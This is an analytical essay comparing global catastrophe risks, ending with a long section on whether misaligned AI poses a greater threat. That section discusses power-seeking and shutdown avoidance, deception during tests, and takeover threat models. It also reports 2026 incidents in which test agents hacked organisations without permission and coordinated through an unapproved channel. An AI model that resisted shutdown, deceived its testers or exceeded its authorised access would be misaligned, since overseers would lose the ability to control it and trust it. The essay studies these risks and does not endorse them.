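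The immediate problems with low fertility are unpaid pensions and a shortage of workers. The economist Charles Jones has raised the deeper worry that living standards could stop rising, because a shrinking population will have fewer people to come up with new ideas. But low fertility would lead to extinction extremely slowly. If women everywhere permanently had 1.5 children each, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before, and ten billion people would become 350 million after ten generations, or roughly 300 years. The population would fall below 5,000, the main forecasting study's threshold for extinction, after about 1,300 years. That leaves plenty of time for birth rates to change, and they have already changed a lot in fifty years.

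### Inequality: how much there is

The richest 10% of people own 75% of the world's wealth and the poorer half own 2%, according to the Irish Examiner's *Just 0.001% hold three times the wealth of poorest half of humanity*, which covers the latest World Inequality Report. The very richest, fewer than 60,000 people, have nearly €1 billion each on average, while someone in the poorer half has about €6,500, according to Bloomberg's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025). The very richest hold about 6% of all wealth, up from almost 4% in 1995.

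Inequality already causes many deaths. Nearly five million children under five died in 2023, mostly in poor countries and mostly of causes that cheap treatment can prevent or cure. The separate claim that inequality threatens civilisation rests mainly on two bodies of work.

### A model of collapse

In 2014 the mathematician Safa Motesharrei and two colleagues published HANDY (Human and Nature Dynamics), a model with four quantities that change over time: the number of commoners, the number of elites, the stock of nature and the stock of stored wealth. Only commoners work. They turn nature into wealth, and both groups live on the wealth. The two central equations are

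change in nature = γ*y*(λ − *y*) − δ*xy*

change in wealth = δ*xy* − commoners' consumption − elites' consumption

Here *y* is the stock of nature and *x* is the number of commoners. Nature regrows at a rate set by γ, up to a maximum stock of λ, and δ measures how fast each commoner depletes it.

The factor κ measures inequality as the ratio of each elite's consumption to each commoner's. When stored wealth falls below a threshold, commoners don't get enough and more of them die. The elites' death rate starts to rise only when wealth has fallen to 1/κ of that threshold, because they get κ times as much. If κ is 100, commoners are already dying in large numbers while the elites notice nothing and keep consuming until it is too late.

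In the model, a society with no elites reaches a steady state if it depletes nature slowly, but collapses if it does so too fast. When elites each consume 100 times as much as a commoner (κ = 100), collapse is hard to avoid. In some runs, the commoners exhaust nature. In others, nature survives, but the elites take so much that the commoners die out, and then the elites starve because nobody is left to feed them. One society that fails this second way looks healthy for centuries first. When the researchers reduced κ to 10 and lowered birth rates, an unequal society could last.

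Newspapers presented this as a NASA study that foretold the end of industrial civilisation. NASA replied that it had neither commissioned nor reviewed the paper. There are more serious objections to the model, which the researchers didn't fit to data from any real society. It leaves out technical progress, trade and any government that might ration food or tax the rich, and its elites contribute nothing. Joseph Tainter, an anthropologist known for his work on collapses, objected that there is no evidence that elite consumption brought down ancient societies. The model is also hard to apply to today's rich, because a billionaire has many thousands of times the wealth of a poor farmer but can't eat thousands of times as much grain. Rich countries do, however, feed a great deal of grain to livestock and turn more into motor fuel.

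HANDY shows how, under its assumptions, inequality could delay a society's response until it was too late. But it can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

### Too many elites

Peter Turchin, who trained as an ecologist and now studies history with mathematical models, has an account that draws on more evidence. In *End Times* (2023) he argues that when wages lag behind economic growth, the gains flow to the top and the number of rich and highly educated people grows. The number of powerful positions doesn't grow with it, so frustrated members of the elite turn against the system and find followers among people whose living standards have stagnated. He measures the pressure by multiplying three things together:

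political stress = popular discontent × competition within the elite × weakness of state finances

Because the terms multiply, stress stays low if any one of them is close to zero. A state with sound finances can survive angry crowds as long as few ambitious people are competing to lead them.

In 2010 Turchin used his theory to forecast in *Nature* that political instability in the United States was likely to peak around 2020. Riots and political violence did increase, and a crowd stormed the Capitol in January 2021. One correct forecast is modest evidence for the theory, especially since a pandemic it did not predict helped make 2020 turbulent. Many historians also doubt that anyone can measure something like competition within the elite across centuries without letting the known outcome influence the choice of measure.

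Even a correct theory of revolts would fall short of a theory of global catastrophe. One of Turchin's cases is the Taiping Rebellion in China, led by Hong Xiuquan, who had repeatedly failed the examinations for government office. The rebellion killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people between 1850 and 1864, about 2% of humanity. Other societies under similar stress, such as Britain in the 1830s and 1840s, reformed instead.

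The long record counts against a simple link between inequality and the collapse of civilisation. Since 1820 the top tenth have always taken more than half of the world's income and the poorer half have never had more than 15%, according to Storyboard18. Civilisation has survived two centuries of this, which suggests that inequality on this scale is not enough to bring it down. The historian Walter Scheidel has also argued that much of the causation runs the other way. In *The Great Leveler* (2017) he found that the large reductions in inequality came mostly from plagues, revolutions, state collapse and wars that mobilised whole populations.

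### Inequality as a risk multiplier

Inequality looks more dangerous when something else has already gone wrong. Whether people starve after a failed harvest depends on whether they can pay for food, and after a small nuclear war there would be enough food for everyone only if countries shared it. *World Inequality Report 2026* (Gómez Carrera, 2025) reports that the wealthiest also account for a much larger share of greenhouse gas emissions. They are also the people best able to pay to avoid the consequences. This resembles the delay in HANDY, except that rich people can read about the damage long before they feel it.

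Inequality is better described as a risk multiplier than as a cause, so its danger depends on how likely other catastrophes are. Someone who thinks nuclear war and runaway pandemics are improbable should not be much more worried because of inequality. Nobody has a good estimate of the size of the multiplier. Some equal societies have handled disasters badly, and some very unequal ones have survived them.

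### Pollution: the deaths that happen now

Of the three, pollution kills the most people today. Air pollution contributed to 7.9 million deaths in 2023, about one in eight worldwide, according to the Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air* (2025). Outdoor fine particles accounted for 4.9 million of these deaths, smoke inside homes (mostly from cooking fires) for 2.8 million, and ground-level ozone for 470,000. These figures add up to more than the total because some people are exposed to more than one pollutant. India and China each had more than two million of the deaths.

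A 2022 update to the work of the Lancet Commission on pollution and health, published in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, put deaths from pollution at nine million in 2019, or one in six of all deaths. This broader count also includes deaths from dirty water and poisons such as lead.

The figure of nine million deaths from air pollution is a statistical estimate, not a count from death certificates. Researchers measure how much pollution people breathe, use medical studies to determine how much each level raises the risk of heart disease, stroke and other illnesses, and calculate how many deaths would not have occurred at that time if the air had been clean. Most of the victims are old, and many would have lived a few years longer, though in poor countries pollution also kills many infants. The totals change by a million or more when researchers revise the risk curves, but all serious estimates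 are large.

At the 2023 rate, air pollution kills about 40 million people in five years, or 0.5% of humanity. That is a twentieth of the threshold for a global catastrophe, and nothing suggests that the rate will rise twentyfold. According to the Health Effects Institute (2025), deaths from chronic illnesses caused by air pollution, such as heart disease and cancer, rose from 5.99 million in 2000 to 6.8 million in 2023, but the population grew faster, so the average person's risk fell.

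Past predictions about pollution have a mixed record, partly because people acted on them. In January 1970 *Life* magazine reported that city dwellers might need gas masks within ten years. In rich countries, at least, they didn't need them after governments passed strict clean-air laws. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed a treaty on the gases two years later. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. Anyone who blames human institutions for pollution should also credit them for this recovery. The problem was easier to solve than most, though, because a few firms made the gases and could sell substitutes.

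One suggested path from chemical pollution to extinction is male infertility. In 2022 a team that included the epidemiologist Shanna Swan reported that average sperm concentration had roughly halved between 1973 and 2018, from 101 to 49 million per millilitre. Swan suspects chemicals in plastics, among other causes. If the decline continued, it could in theory leave men infertile. Critics reply that laboratories have changed how they count sperm and that the kinds of men who volunteer may have changed too. The 2018 average is still about three times the level below which doctors start to worry, and clinics can help couples conceive with very few sperm. The reported decline deserves study as a health problem but is unlikely to cause extinction.

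### Seven crossed boundaries

The more serious argument about pollution concerns the planet as a whole. In 2009 a group of scientists led by Johan Rockström proposed nine "planetary boundaries", limits on processes that keep the Earth stable. Their standard was the Holocene, the period of about 11,700 years in which people developed farming and cities. Researchers track each process with one or two measurements. One of the climate measurements is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which has a boundary of 350 parts per million and is now above 420.

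Seven of the nine boundaries are breached in PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), the yearly assessment by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* sorts them by severity:

| Zone | Processes |
|---|---|
| High risk | Climate change; loss of species and natural plant growth; nitrogen and phosphorus from fertiliser; synthetic chemicals and plastics |
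| Increasing risk | Clearing of forests and other land; changes to fresh water; ocean acidification |
| Safe | Ozone layer; particles in the air |

Airborne particles contribute to millions of deaths a year, but globally they are within the safe zone for their planetary boundary. That boundary is based on their effect on climate and rainfall, and they exceed it only in some regions, such as South Asia. A process can therefore be deadly without threatening the planet's stability, and the reverse may also be true.

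IEMA's *Six out of nine planetary boundaries breached, scientists warn* notes that crossing a planetary boundary raises the risk of irreversible damage but does not bring drastic change overnight. Carbon dioxide passed its boundary of 350 parts per million in the late 1980s, and the human population and life expectancy have both risen since.

That comparison is only slightly reassuring, because ice sheets and oceans respond over centuries. A better criticism is that several of the nine processes have no known global tipping point. In 2018 the ecologist José Montoya and two colleagues argued that this is true of biodiversity, where losses do harm from the first species onwards. Defenders of the framework reply that the boundaries are set cautiously and don't need a sharp threshold beyond each one. That is a fair defence of using them to guide policy, but it also means that the number of boundaries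 crossed, seven out of nine, doesn't measure how close humanity is to catastrophe. The researchers don't estimate the probability of one.

### How warm it will get

The world has warmed by roughly 1.4°C since pre-industrial times, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme concluded that warming will certainly pass 1.5°C, the more ambitious limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Under current policies, warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 and keep rising, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The figure would be 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, or 2.1°C if they also meet their longer-term targets for net-zero emissions.

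In the best case that UNEP considered, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. This requires countries to cut emissions by 18% between 2025 and 2030, but their pledges amount to 5 to 8%. It also requires them to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, or about eight years of present emissions, with methods that nobody has tried on anything like that scale.

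Still, the outlook has improved over the longer run. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). UNEP's estimate of warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). A change in method accounted for about a third of that fall, as Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* points out. In 2026 the estimate for pledges got worse again, partly because the United States formally left the Paris Agreement.

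Climate science has a better forecasting record than Malthus or Ehrlich. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007, and 14 were consistent with what happened after adjusting for actual emissions. Those projections were about physics, whereas predictions of how warming will affect societies also depend on guesses about how people will respond, the kind of guess Ehrlich got wrong.

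### Climate change as a global catastrophe

Most of the expected deaths from climate change would come too slowly to count as a global catastrophe under the five-year definition. In 2021 Daniel Bressler estimated that an emissions path leading to about 4°C of warming would cause 83 million extra deaths from heat by 2100. That is more than died in the Second World War, but it averages about a million a year. He left out deaths from hunger, floods and war, and he assumed much more warming than UNEP projects under current policies.

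A faster disaster would probably come from a food shortage. A handful of regions grow most of the world's traded grain, and heat or drought could hit several of them in the same year. In 2025 Andrew Hultgren and colleagues estimated that each extra degree of warming reduces the world's food supply by about 120 calories per person per day, around 4% of what people eat, even after farmers adapt. Better seeds and methods could make up that loss if it came over decades, but a sudden loss would be harder to absorb. In the model of nuclear famine, a 7% loss of crop calories over five years left 255 million people without food once countries stopped trading food. A climate shock would have to be considerably larger, and last for years, to kill 800 million.

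Tipping points, at which a part of the climate shifts to a new state and does not easily return, are the most likely source of such a shock. The Atlantic current that carries warm water north could fail, which would cool northern Europe and move the tropical rains that hundreds of millions of farmers rely on. Scientists disagree about how likely this is before 2100. The "collapse of habitability" has already begun on low-lying islands, according to a UN report covered in Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. For the islanders this loss is as permanent as any catastrophe, but they are a very small share of humanity.

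Climate change may also raise the risk of war. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and both depend on rivers fed by Himalayan snow and ice. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, India suspended the 1960 treaty under which the two countries shared the water. Scarcer water would make the next crisis worse, although warming did not cause this one. Helping to set off a nuclear war may be the most plausible way for climate change to contribute to the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity.

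### Could warming end the species?

The case for taking extinction seriously rests mainly on how little is known about extreme warming. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that scientists have studied warming above 3°C too little given how likely it is, and that nobody has properly examined how failures of food, finance and government might set each other off. Warming by 2100 could also exceed the best estimate, because the climate may be more sensitive to carbon dioxide than most scientists think, or because warming may release more carbon from soils and permafrost. In a 2019 simulation by a group at the California Institute of Technology, the low clouds that shade much of the subtropical ocean broke up above about 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and the world warmed by about a further 8°C.

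Heat could then make large regions unlivable. People cool down by sweating, which stops working when the air is too hot and humid. In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber put the limit at a wet-bulb temperature (the reading on a thermometer wrapped in a damp cloth) of 35°C. A healthy person resting in the shade would die after some hours above it. They calculated that some places would pass the limit at about 7°C of global warming, and most of the land where people now live at 11 to 12°C. Later experiments on volunteers suggest that the real limit is several degrees lower, so dangerous conditions would arrive with less warming.

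These figures also show why extinction is unlikely. Current policies lead to less than 3°C of warming by 2100, and a concentration of 1,200 parts per million is nearly three times the present level. Even in the extreme case, the land around the Arctic and in the far south would stay cool enough for people. About 50 million years ago, the Earth was more than 10°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, and mammals spread across it. The warming then was far slower than today's, and there were no cities or wheat fields, so it is weak evidence of how many people would survive. But extinction would require almost nobody to survive anywhere, and no one has described how warming alone would cause that. Scientists also consider it practically impossible for burning fossil fuels to cause a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans boil away, as may have happened on Venus.

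Kemp and colleagues would reply that the lack of a described path proves little because so few people have looked for one. They have a point about research priorities, but an unexplored possibility is not evidence of a high probability. Climate change is also among the most studied hazards.

### From present harm to extinction

Pollution does the clearest large-scale harm today, killing eight or nine million people a year. Inequality comes next, though its harm is harder to separate from that of poverty and bad government. Population growth adds to the strain in some of the poorest countries, but it is hard to attribute many deaths to it alone.

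Of the problems these three charges cover, only climate change has a reasonably well-described path to global catastrophe, through several harvests failing at once or through war. Both paths require governments to make things worse, by hoarding food or by fighting, so inequality and population pressure would affect how many people died. None of the three charges has a convincing path to extinction. Extreme warming comes closest, but it would require either emissions far above those now expected or a climate much more sensitive than the evidence suggests, and something else would also have to kill the survivors in the coolest places.

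## The argument that advanced AI is the larger threat

Nuclear war and extreme heat would probably leave survivors who might rebuild. People who consider advanced AI a greater danger argue that it could take away even that chance. Their case depends on reasoning about systems that don't exist yet.

In outline, the argument is that firms and states will learn to build very capable AI and will have strong reasons to use it. They will struggle to give it the goals they intend, or to check which goals it has. Power is useful for most goals, so the AI will have a reason to gain it, keep it and resist correction. If it succeeds, people may never get control back.

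### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, estimated probabilities for the premises in this outline in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand reasonably well how power over people would affect those plans. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true.

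| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
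| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first four figures multiply to about 14%, the implied chance that misaligned AI will do at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. A trillion dollars is about the cost of six hurricanes like Katrina, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at $16 trillion. Carlsmith thought people would more likely than not contain damage on that scale, so he gave the next step only 40%. Multiplying by his last two figures lowers the probability to about 5%.

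In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, in a note that gave no new figures for the separate premises. Even the original estimate was imprecise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He offered the figures mainly to help people find out where they disagree, and they are useful for that but are poor evidence of how large the risk is.

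Splitting a risk into many steps can also make the estimate too low. Few people like to give any step a probability near 100%, so each extra step tends to lower the product. Carlsmith checked for this by rewriting the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a more basic objection, that Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen and not what must go right for people to be safe. If safety needed five separate successes, each with an 80% chance, the chance of all five would be 33%, so someone mildly optimistic about each step would still arrive at a risk of 67%.

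Carlsmith also had doubts in the other direction. He suspected that detailed predictions about the future usually turn out wrong, and he admitted that most people he discussed the risk with were already worried about it.

### Will anyone build it?

In 2025 Brookings, an American think tank, argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were no longer improving as rapidly as they had in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was only a modest improvement and made up answers about 37% of the time. Many researchers also doubted that learning to predict the next word would ever produce AI as generally capable as a person.

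Later measurements count against the claim that progress had stalled. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this length at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. By May METR was running short of hard enough tasks and warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Most of these tasks involve software and have a clear right answer, so they are a weak guide to how well AI could run a company or a war. But the trend makes it harder to argue that the technology will stall soon.

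Carlsmith's premise about incentives can hold even if nobody wants dangerous AI. For example, if people want tables and flammable tables are the cheapest to make, there is an incentive to make flammable tables. His main doubt about it was that firms might get all they needed from narrow tools that make no plans of their own. That has become less likely because the leading developers now sell agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

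If both premises are now treated as settled and Carlsmith's other figures are kept, the result is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. Progress in AI since 2021 can therefore at most roughly double his original estimate. Anyone with a much higher or lower estimate has to disagree with him about goals and control.

### Goals that are hard to specify and check

Programmers give a modern AI system its goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour that scores well in training and hoping the system learns the goal they intended. Sometimes the score measures that goal badly. In one simulated garden, an agent that scored well when it could see no dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. In other cases, the score is fine but the system learns something else that happened to work in training. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys, it collected them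 and ignored the chests.

Checking a large AI system's goals is difficult because researchers can read only a little of what happens inside it. A system with a goal its makers would forbid would have a reason to behave well during tests. Still, Carlsmith gave his premise about the difficulty of alignment a probability of only 40%. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems and thought the threat of lawsuits and regulation would make firms careful. Deception would also succeed only if the system had a goal that depended on being in use later and nobody caught it.

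The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the argument's most thorough critics, thinks that examples like the tomatoes prove little about advanced AI, because the agents in them were very simple, whereas language models are trained on a vast amount of writing about what people value. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he tested a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI ordered to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. He gave the same order to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

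Thorstad's test shows that GPT-4o could recognise a monstrous plan when someone described it. It is weaker evidence of what a system will do hours into a task, when nobody is asking it moral questions and a shortcut would raise its score. His argument about the size of the failures is stronger. An AI that cares slightly too much about green tea is misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so highly that enough of it would outweigh that harm, and no published failure comes close to either.

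### Instrumental convergence

The argument that wrong goals would lead to a struggle for power depends on an idea called **instrumental convergence**. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that some things are useful for almost any goal. A system can't cure cancer or win at chess if it's switched off, and more money and computing power would usually help with either goal. Very different systems might therefore all try to stay on, gain resources and keep their goals unchanged, even if they had no hatred of people.

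Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals, but says it doesn't follow that many agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently, as the argument requires. He points out that money would help him with most of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

However, Thorstad wants proof that a *wide range* of intelligent agents would go that far, which is more than Carlsmith's argument needs. Its premise is that *some* of the systems in use would seek power, and that the effects would add up. If thousands of organisations run such systems and a few are careless, the worst systems matter more than the typical one. But well-behaved AI systems could help to contain the others, and Carlsmith's 40% estimate for the step to full disempowerment is consistent with that.

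#### A theorem about shutdown

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give instrumental convergence a mathematical basis. In a simple example, an agent can either let people shut it down or enter a room with three places where it could stay, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown has the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, the agent does best by staying on.

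To generalise this, Turner and colleagues defined an agent's power in a state *s* as

power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in that state now and *V*(*s*) is the total reward from now on if the agent acts as well as it can. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. E means the average over all the goals the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes any credit for the present, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. They proved that if one state offers every option that another does, and perhaps more, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards give it more power as give it less. Shutdown offers a single option, which is to stay off, so most shufflings favour avoiding it.

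Thorstad accepts the proof but denies that it supports the larger argument. Avoiding shutdown falls far short of ruling the world, and an agent with more power in this sense might use it to save whales. He also shows how easily the result changes if shutdown is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that agents will tend to choose it. One could object that a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as one dull outcome, but then counting states is also a poor guide to how it would treat shutdown.

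His best objection is that training doesn't choose goals at random. A man who helps an old lady across the road could, mathematically, have had the opposite values and robbed her, but it isn't luck that he doesn't. The theorem covers all possible goals, and training, however imperfect, makes some far more likely than others. So the proof shows why power-seeking would be useful, but it is very weak evidence of how often real systems will seek power. Estimating that requires studying the systems themselves.

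### Could people stop it in time?

Popular versions of the argument often compare people with chimpanzees, whose future now depends on a more intelligent species. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reply that intelligence has rarely decided which species survive. For example, early land plants probably helped cause a mass extinction about 370 million years ago, and many of the species that died out were surely more intelligent than plants. Carlsmith also finds the comparison weak, partly because people can shape the AI they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

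Richards and colleagues, who are AI researchers, also argue that humanity would pass many checkpoints before AI could wipe it out. People provide the electricity, chips and data centres that AI needs. An AI that killed them would soon stop working, so a very intelligent one should want to preserve humanity, just as people should want to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. AI could do without people only if machines ran everything from mines to chip factories, and robots are improving far more slowly than software. Each step towards that economy would give people a chance to reconsider, and so would any decision to give AI control of weapons. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, made a similar point when he asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because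 people might misuse it.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, divide the checkpoints into those before and after someone builds a superintelligence. They doubt that the later ones would work. A system far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. It would expect people to try to shut it down and would prepare for that. Before such a system exists, people could still decide not to build it, but they would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop. New abilities often surprise developers, and competition encourages firms to play down the risks. In 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause, but no leading laboratory joined.

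The part of this reply about superintelligence relies heavily on how superintelligence is defined. A system that is better than people at nearly everything will by definition outwit them, but intelligence alone can't produce a chip factory. Richards and colleagues are right that AI's physical needs would make a sudden extinction difficult, but those needs do much less to protect human control. An AI could get people to work for it by paying, deceiving or threatening them. It would have a reason to keep power-station workers alive, but it wouldn't need to let them make any decisions.

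### What 2026 added

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write. The report, published in February, concluded that AI systems didn't yet have the abilities they would need to escape human control, but were improving in relevant areas, such as working on their own. It also warned that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which makes good results less reassuring.

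In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated but exchanged messages through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

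These incidents are good evidence that capable agents can break rules, gain access and work together to pursue an ordinary objective. Before them, the best-known examples of such behaviour came from simple simulations or from tests designed to provoke it. The incidents also count against Schmidt's confidence that people would notice. OpenAI says it identified its own agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

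The incidents don't show that any system was aiming for lasting power over people. The agents were in tests that called for hacking, so breaking into computers was close to what their operators had asked for. People regained control each time, and the damage was far less than a trillion dollars. Thorstad could fairly say that the incidents support the claim that agents will sometimes seek power, but not that they will seek it to a catastrophic degree.

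Carlsmith expected early failures to lead to recalls, new rules and greater caution, and to some extent they did. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and stopped more of it after another incident in September. It also shelved a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters. So a laboratory will sometimes stop at a checkpoint, which the failed call for a pause in 2023 had given reason to doubt. But OpenAI made these decisions alone and could reverse them, and its competitors were free to carry on.

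### How hard it would be to kill everyone

A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American research institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy, tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, describes the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American.

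The team concluded that nuclear weapons would not be enough. Even if an AI fired all the world's warheads at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

Disease was more worrying. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, far above the extinction threshold of 5,000. The team thought that a combination of germs could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would also have to find and kill people in communities that had cut themselves off.

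Ordinary global warming wouldn't be enough either, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The AI would have to get factories to produce the gases without inspectors noticing.

None of this could happen by accident. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it had that aim, control of the necessary weapons or factories, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running after society collapsed. They thought it plausible that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

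RAND's finding is the best available answer to claims that AI could easily cause human extinction, but it is less comforting than it first appears because the team disproved its own hypothesis. The team also studied three known dangers, so it could say little about weapons not yet invented.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes a different objection, that an AI in control would have no need to hurry. Past genocides show how easily rulers can kill a population they already control, even with simple technology, and an AI that people could never remove could take as long as necessary. This reply assumes that the AI has already taken over, which is the point in dispute. But it shows that the difficulty of killing everyone protects people mainly while they are still in charge.

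Humanity could also lose control to AI and survive. Carlsmith's sixth premise is that losing control would be an existential catastrophe. Some people doubt this because a sufficiently intelligent AI might come to see what is truly good. Carlsmith isn't convinced, because making a program better at trying to lose at chess will not lead it to discover that winning is right. He accepts that people may one day do well to share power with AI, but wants them to choose that deliberately.

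### Four ways to survive

Most critics attack only one step of the argument. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead put the burden of proof on optimists to explain how humanity will survive. They find four main routes to survival, all of which must fail for AI to destroy humanity. Science may never produce AI powerful enough to do this (a technical plateau), or humanity may ban such AI (a cultural plateau). If powerful AI does arrive, its goals may give it no reason to destroy people (alignment), or people may be able to detect and disable any system that would try to (oversight).

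Each route has problems. A technical plateau would have to hold despite heavy investment and AI systems that help to improve AI. A cultural plateau would require rival states and firms to give up something each of them wants, and probably only a frightening accident would persuade them. For alignment, an AI that cared only about obscure mathematics would be enough, but it would still use electricity and computers that people want. Firms would also have no use for it, so they would build others. Goldstein's earlier work, on which Thorstad draws, was more hopeful about alignment. Oversight depends on fallible people and switches, and each new ability may arrive before the safeguards against it.

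To show how much depends on starting assumptions, Cappelen and colleagues calculate the risk using those of five imaginary people. The figure for each route is its chance of success if the routes to its left have failed.

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
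| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

They conclude that anyone who thinks the risk is negligible must be very confident about something. To put the risk below 1%, a person who gives every route equal odds must give each at least a 68% chance. That is a fair challenge to people who dismiss the subject, but the figures in the table are illustrations and are not based on data.

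These estimates also can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5%. Cappelen and colleagues count the loss of meaningful human choice as destruction, and they look thousands of years ahead, while Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070. The longer period makes oversight look especially hopeless. If it had a 0.1% chance of fatal failure each year, the chance of at least one such failure over a thousand years would be about 63%. But by the same calculation, almost any constant risk becomes large over a thousand years, including the risk of nuclear war, so a fair comparison between AI and other risks has to use the same period for both.

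### What sets AI apart from older threats

People who rank AI first usually say that it differs in kind from other dangers. It could adapt to whatever people did to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts it with radioactive waste, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A misaligned AI might resist containment, and be more intelligent than the people trying to contain it. Deterrence could also fail. It works between states because each knows where to retaliate, but an AI might have copies in many countries and no capital city to threaten.

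Human enemies adapt all the time, and germs evolve resistance to drugs without any plan. An opponent that planned better than everyone trying to contain it would be new, but such an opponent is only as likely as superintelligence, or something close to it.

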